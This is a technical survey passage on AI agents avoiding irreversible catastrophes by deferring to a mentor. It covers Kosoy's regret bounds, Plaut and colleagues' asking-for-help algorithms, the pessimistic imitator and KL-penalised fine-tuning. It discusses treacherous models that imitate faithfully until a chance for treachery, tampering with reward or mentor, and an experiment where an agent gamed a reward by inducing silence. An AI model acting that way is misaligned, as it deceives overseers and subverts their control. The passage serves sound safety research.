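Let $\alpha = 1-\gamma$, so the agent plans about $1/\alpha$ rounds ahead. Kosoy proves that, with suitable choices of $\eta$ and $T$, the regret is at most of order $\alpha^{1/4}$, where the largest possible total reward is scaled to 1. The number of deferrals is typically of order $\alpha^{-1/4}$. Ignoring all other factors, an agent that plans 100 million rounds ahead would lose about 1% of the reward and defer about a hundred times.

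The other factors matter, though. Averaged over the $N$ hypotheses, the regret is at most

$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar{\mathfrak t}}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha T\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{\alpha T\ln N}{\eta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+|\mathcal A|\right)\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\bar{\mathfrak t}$ measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be.

The term $\eta N$ bounds the regret from possibly discarding the true hypothesis. Each time the agent discards hypotheses, the probability that the true one's weight has fallen below $\eta$ is at most $\eta$. This can happen at most $N-1$ times before there is nothing left to discard, so the probability of ever losing the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$. Once it is gone, the test in step 2 no longer protects the agent, which could enter a trap and lose everything, so the proof counts the whole probability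 as regret.

The term $\bar{\mathfrak t}/T$ covers the loss from changing plans every $T$ rounds, the square root covers the loss from following wrong hypotheses while the agent is still learning, and the last term covers the loss from deferring. When the agent defers over a disputed action, hypotheses with a combined weight of at least $\eta$ assign a probability above $\varepsilon$ to the mentor taking it, while others with a combined weight of at least $\eta$ assign zero. Observing the mentor's action therefore provides information of order $\eta\varepsilon$ or more. The agent needs only $\ln N$ in total to identify the true hypothesis, so it defers at most about $\ln N/(\eta\varepsilon)$ times on average.

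A high threshold $\eta$ may exclude the true hypothesis, while a low one makes the agent ask about remote possibilities and learn little from each answer. Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink as $\alpha^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow as $\alpha^{-1/4}$, which brings all four terms down to order $\alpha^{1/4}$. The agent becomes more cautious the further ahead it plans. The designers must choose the discount factor beforehand because the same settings don't work for every horizon.

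### A million hypotheses

The formula above bounds the average regret over all hypotheses, so regret can still be large under a few of them. A bound that holds whichever hypothesis is true is larger by a factor of $N$ and grows as $N^{1.5}\alpha^{1/4}$.

With a million hypotheses, $N^{1.5}$ is a billion. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 0.01 only when $\alpha$ is about $10^{-44}$. An agent making a trillion decisions a second would need more than a hundred trillion times the age of the universe to complete the corresponding horizon. A million hypotheses is not many, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the world produce that number. Each further question multiplies the required horizon by 64.

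The averaged bound is much less extreme and grows only as the square root of $N$. With a million hypotheses, it falls below 0.01 when $\alpha$ is about $10^{-20}$. The same very fast agent would get through that horizon in about three years.

Both figures come from upper bounds, so they don't prove that the agent must perform this badly. For example, suppose there are a million actions and a million possible worlds, and each world has a different safe action, with all the others fatal. The agent defers once, sees the mentor take the safe action, and rules out every false hypothesis. Its regret is zero, although the worst-case bound is useless at any realistic horizon. Kosoy expected that bounds in terms of other quantities, such as the number of states and actions, were possible, and left them for later. The theorem shows that learning with traps is possible in principle, but until someone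 proves a better bound for realistic sets of hypotheses, it gives almost no assurance about an agent with a rich model of the world.

### Can a mentor be sane?

The first condition of ε-sanity requires the mentor's chance of taking a fatal action to be exactly zero. If every hypothesis allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that the mentor would take a fatal action by mistake, that action would pass the test in step 2. The theorem excludes such hypotheses, and therefore any realistic description of a tired human operator.

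As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the mentor must also cope with situations that only the agent would bring about. A commenter raised this problem with Kosoy, giving the example of an AI that hands control to a mentor while carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor. A mentor who doesn't understand reactors may do something disastrous, even if they act sensibly when working alone.

Kosoy agreed that a mentor might be sane alone but not when working with the AI. Even if the AI behaved exactly like the mentor, its reasoning would be hidden, so the real mentor could not take over halfway and continue the same policy. She suggested that the mentor keep a "diary" recording as much of their reasoning as possible. The diary would count as part of the environment, and because the agent limits itself to what the mentor might do, it would have to maintain the diary too. A mentor taking over could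 then read the plan.

The commenter replied that having the AI write out its reactor plan first is essentially transparency, the familiar and unsolved problem of getting an AI to explain itself. Kosoy agreed but saw an advantage in not needing a separate technique to add transparency. The mentor would not build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the agent wouldn't either.

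This is a good answer to the charge that the diary adds nothing, but much of the original difficulty remains. The agent may write any entry the mentor might have written, and a mentor who doesn't understand reactors might write a wrong one. Kosoy also had to assume that the diary has no side effects on the world, and she presented the idea as something she would like to formalise, not as a result.

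Cohen raised a different objection in a comment on the "merely sane" post. One proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, and he suspected that the result therefore applied only to ergodic environments, which have no traps. This seems to be a misreading, since ergodicity also requires a way back to the starting state. The two-action trap satisfies Kosoy's assumption but is not ergodic. The assumption only excludes states that no sequence of actions could reach, and dropping those makes no difference to the agent.

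### Corrupted mentors

Kosoy also extended the result to tampering with the reward or the mentor. She calls a state corrupt if the mentor and the reward are no longer reliable there. The mentor has to be sane only in uncorrupt states, but must never take an action that leads to a corrupt one. The proof merges all the corrupt states into a single state that the agent can't leave and where the reward is always 0. Corruption is then one more trap, so a regret bound of order $\alpha^{1/4}$ follows as before. This requires that the agent can stay uncorrupted while losing almost no reward, and that the hypotheses all assign the same rewards in uncorrupt states.

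The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, says in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that this ensures such tampering never happens. That claim is a little too strong, because the agent may still discard the true hypothesis. But the approach is attractive because designers don't need a separate theory of tampering. MIRI adds that the protection from traps covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

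Kosoy called the assumptions about the mentor unrealistic for humans. The assumptions also rule out the use she cared about most, having an AI prevent catastrophes. They require a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe without help, but a mentor who needs an AI to stop other, dangerous AIs cannot do that.

### Later work

Kosoy's next variant, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017), addressed this by allowing a small probability that the mentor's policy leads to catastrophe. In that setting, the agent can prevent catastrophes that the mentor alone would fail to prevent.

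In March 2021 she proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, a design that goes further. It aims to keep the AI from making things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had carried on alone. The mentor regularly estimates how likely the task is to succeed or fail over the coming hours or months. The agent picks a promising action from among those the mentor might well have taken, rather than searching for the best possible one.

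Suppose the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. If the agent draws five courses of action from an accurate model of the mentor and follows whichever looks best, the chance of disaster is at most 5%, however badly it chooses among the five. The agent takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs this added risk. The mentor no longer has to be infallible, but now has to give well-calibrated estimates, which is hard for a task such as solving AI alignment.

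Some admirers of this work don't expect it to lead to a powerful AI. One criticism is that a learner that only reweights a list of hypotheses will never invent new concepts as people do. To invent them, an AI may have to choose which thoughts to pursue, and it might then develop goals its designers never intended. Kosoy agrees that such an AI must choose its thoughts and has tried to formalise that choice, but she doesn't think this invalidates her approach.

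In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy still lists traps as an open problem. She notes that when an environment may contain traps, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so there is probably no fast general method. The delegative algorithm avoids this calculation by planning for one hypothesis at a time and relying on the mentor for safety. But it depends on realizability, and much of her later work has tried to relax that assumption. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can predict some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

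Physicalist Superimitation, the alignment method Kosoy proposes in the 2023 overview, is based on this theory and would have the AI learn the user's values and act on them. As of April 2026, Kosoy's most recent technical posts were about regret bounds for infra-Bayesian decision-making and about learners that may give several answers at once, and none of them extends the 2019 bound.

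## Whether the guarantees hold for large problems and neural networks

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Kosoy's both need an exact posterior. Updating it requires running every hypothesis on the data, and a set rich enough to describe the real world contains far too many hypotheses for that. Kosoy's algorithm works with a finite list, but its guarantee weakens as the list grows. Some researchers have therefore tried to do without a posterior, while others have asked how much of the guarantee would still hold if neural networks were used in place of the exact posterior.

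### Asking for help without a posterior

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with a measure of similarity between situations. At each step the agent sees a state, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or defers to the mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability and learns only from what the mentor does.

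Their main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. For some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

If $L = 2$ and two states are 0.01 apart, an agent that copies the mentor's action from one state to the other adds at most two percentage points to the risk.

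This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case the probability of catastrophe tends to 1, even when the mentor would certainly avoid it. In their construction, states are random points on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two actions. The line consists of equal sections, each with one safe action. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its borders, so neighbouring sections can have opposite safe actions without violating local generalization.

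The agent learns nothing about other sections from an answer in one section. Suppose that $L = 1$, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite *VC dimension*. This is the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy matching every way of assigning two actions to those states. Policies of the form "take *a* below some threshold and *b* above it" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them takes *b* in a lower state and *a* in a higher one. They also assume that the environment doesn't concentrate the next state too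 heavily in a small region. Without this restriction, the class has to meet a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use an algorithm with three steps:

1. An ordinary learner proposes an action. It keeps weights on candidate mentor policies and updates them by asking the mentor at random times.
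2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it defers and stores the mentor's answer.

The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance test limits the risk of catastrophe that each one adds to $L\varepsilon$. With one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks for help about 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 1$, those mistakes add at most about 3 percentage points to the total risk. For longer runs the designers choose a smaller $\varepsilon$, and the total added risk tends to zero.

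The 2025 work also covers ordinary rewards in environments with traps and infinitely many states. It defines regret as how much less total reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided has high regret. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee doesn't count that loss. The 2025 proof shows that regret is at most $T+1$ times the bound on added catastrophe risk, where $T$ is the number of steps. Since that bound tends to zero, regret grows more slowly than $T$. But because regret is measured against the mentor, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will outperform a mediocre mentor, whereas Kosoy's theorem does.

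### The cost of many dimensions

The number of requests grows at most in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, again ignoring constants, this gives:

| Dimensions | Exponent | Requests for help | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% |

To reduce the share to 3% in ten dimensions, the agent would need about $10^{33}$ steps. The bound on regret has the same exponent, so in ten dimensions it allows the agent to lose about half the available reward over a million steps. These are upper bounds, and a real problem may be easier. But they grow because the number of examples needed to have one near every point rises exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

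The algorithm also has the computational problem. The learner keeps weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. The standard bound on the size of such a set, which the 2024 paper uses, is $(41/\delta)^d$ for accuracy $\delta$ and VC dimension $d$. With $d = 10$ and an accuracy of one in a million, the bound is about $10^{76}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this step takes a lot of computation and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

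Local generalization also depends heavily on the distance measure. Suppose the states are camera images of burritos, and the only visible sign of poison is a slight discoloration. The mentor would serve one burrito and throw away another that looks almost the same. The assumption then holds only if $L$ is very large, which makes the bound useless, or if the measure puts the two images far apart. A measure that does so already contains the knowledge of danger that the agent was supposed to get from its mentor.

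Plaut and colleagues answer this objection with a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding of the images would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, so it doesn't have to build this encoding or know $L$. Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar states is more tractable than building a full encoding.

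This seems right, because a detector can flag an odd X-ray without knowing what is wrong with it. But the theorem requires exact distances. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. A detector that misses the discoloration would let the agent serve the poisoned burrito without asking.

### The pessimistic imitator

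A program that only imitates its mentor doesn't need a posterior over worlds, because it only has to predict the mentor. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) ranks its models of the mentor by posterior weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and defers to the mentor with the remaining probability.

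Suppose one top model gives actions *a* and *b* probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes *a* with probability 0.4 and *b* with probability 0.3, and defers with probability 0.3. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. The probability that the true model stays in the top set forever is at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues use this to bound how likely the imitator is to cause any event that would be very unlikely if the mentor always acted.

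They also limit deferral. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of deferring at step $t$ and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\theta_t^3\right]\le |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Deferrals may still be infinite in number, but they become rarer. Since $\alpha$ must be smaller than $w$, the bound grows roughly as the fourth power of $1/w$, which Cohen and colleagues call disappointing.

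In their toy example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator has 531,441 models of the travel agent, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it deferred an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this case is about $10^{50}$. The imitator can therefore do far better than its guarantee, at least when the wrong models are wrong in ordinary ways.

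Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment concerns the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own. Such a treacherous model might predict the mentor perfectly until a false prediction would best serve its goals. Christiano asked what happens with $N$ hypotheses, only one of them correct, if each of the others can predict correctly until one of $N$ dangerous decisions and then err. Cohen agreed that the number of queries could grow at least in proportion to $N$, since each false model might err at a different time and so require a separate query.

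Cohen thought this unlikely in practice because most wrong models fail early, so the first few observations eliminate many of them at once. Treacherous models also have no individual reason to err at different times, and if many would err at the same important moment, one query exposes them all. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid a moment when it expected a query. He argued that with a billion such models and a billion queries, people would still suffer about as much harm as a model could do at its billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

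They also disagreed about how many treacherous models would outweigh the true one. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if, in a model a trillion bits long, an honest version needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one. The treacherous version would then have $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the prior weight, and a number of queries proportional to that ratio would be hopeless. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a treacherous one must compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano pointed out that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines if it generates the subroutine instead of storing it.

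Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when the mentor always makes the same choice in the same situation. The designers discard every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$ and assume that the treacherous ones together weigh at most $\epsilon$. The agent acts only if the hypotheses favouring one of two actions outweigh the rest by more than $\epsilon$, so the treacherous ones cannot determine which action it takes. While the surviving hypotheses together weigh much more than $\epsilon$, each query eliminates a large share of them. Near the end, a query may eliminate only one hypothesis of weight $\delta$, so the total number of queries is roughly $\epsilon/\delta$. Christiano accepted that this settled the question for such mentors, but thought $\epsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more.

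Evan Hubinger doubted that the method would carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, produces something like the single most probable model instead of a ranked set of models. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained the same way tend to behave alike. If they share an error, they will agree on it and the agent won't defer.

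### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers commonly use an imitator in another way when fine-tuning language models. They train a model to predict human text, then reward it for good answers and penalise it for moving too far from the original predictor. The penalty is usually the *KL divergence*, which measures how much evidence the new behaviour gives, on average, that it did not come from the predictor. A divergence of $b$ nats corresponds to odds of about $e^b$ to 1.

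Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* why this can fail. If a person would never take some action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that is certain to take it once has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person. An imitator that reasons carefully about unfamiliar situations has to give such actions some probability, because its data don't rule them out.

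Their proof resembles the one for doomed copies in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem, but here the copies make the agent more dangerous. Every model of the person has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then tries to maximize reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the original's weight, and an agent can follow its plan for a penalty of about 14 nats. More training data helps only when simple events occur in it for the first time, since they can then no longer be a twin's trigger. The complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

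They tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral model played the student. The reward was a second program's rating of how positive each student reply sounded. Each episode ended at 256 tokens (word fragments), and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

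With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget to establish the silence and very little to maintain it. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Cohen and colleagues argue that real teachers would respond this way in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, the probability that corresponds to 10 nats. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

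This supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour to which an imitator gives too much probability. The experimenters acknowledge that it doesn't test the more worrying claim that the plans with the highest reward are simple. The result comes from only six trained agents, after they discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the pessimistic imitator instead. The imitator probably never gives an action more probability than the person would, so an agent within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the person. But sometimes no action stays within the limit, and the agent must stop and ask for help. They call this continuing need for oversight a possibly significant drawback. They couldn't test the proposal because nobody knew how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They thought a group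 of networks might be a start, but were reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe was possible unless there was a strong argument that it covered all the important hypotheses.

### Experiments with trained agents

Early experiments on simpler agents showed how hard it is to recognise when to ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the test, it could be anywhere, and an agent without help usually ran past it to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

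The mentor was another program, trained on the test levels. Using 1,000 levels for each experiment, Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for having the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure which action to take. All five worked better than no help, but the agent mostly asked once it had reached the wall and rarely when it met the misplaced coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than these rules, probably because some of the help came early enough to matter.

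They also tried a detector of unusual observations, which did about as well as asking at random when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen. To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask, and both did far better than every other method. One took the screen as input and asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the agent's internal representation as input. It asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned to represent the coin. A distance measure built on that representation would also miss the coin.

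The experiment covered one game, and asking for help didn't reduce the agent's reward. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) did reduce the reward when agents asked for help. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and trained more than 2,600 policies. The agents trained without the expert, then faced unfamiliar tasks in which they could ask it for help.

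No method came first in more than three environments, and random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's confidence significantly outperformed a detector of unusual inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues also trained reference policies with direct access to the expert and the test tasks. Generating the candidate policies with this training brought substantial gains in 10 environments, which suggests that better rules for asking exist but current methods don't search for sufficiently complex ones. The experts were programs, and every task restarted after each episode, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well these methods prevent permanent damage.

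*Act or Escalate?* (2026) examines whether agents based on language models hand decisions to a human when they should. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as having to request a human review, a model should request one whenever its chance of error exceeds 10%. On five tasks, including loan approval and content moderation, the models estimated their own accuracy poorly and were inconsistent about when they requested a review. Their behaviour also varied substantially between models, so a threshold that suits one may be unsafe for another.

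*ReDAct* (2026) uses a larger language model as the mentor instead of a human. A small model acts by default and hands over to the larger one when its uncertainty about a proposed action passes a threshold. This saves human time, but Hubinger's concern about similar networks applies too, since the larger model may share the smaller one's mistakes.

Timing matters most when an action is irreversible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats deferral as a problem of deciding when to stop. An agent that waits may learn whether it needs help, but it also risks taking an action that help can no longer undo. The CoinRun agents mostly waited to ask for help until they reached the wall, after passing the coin.
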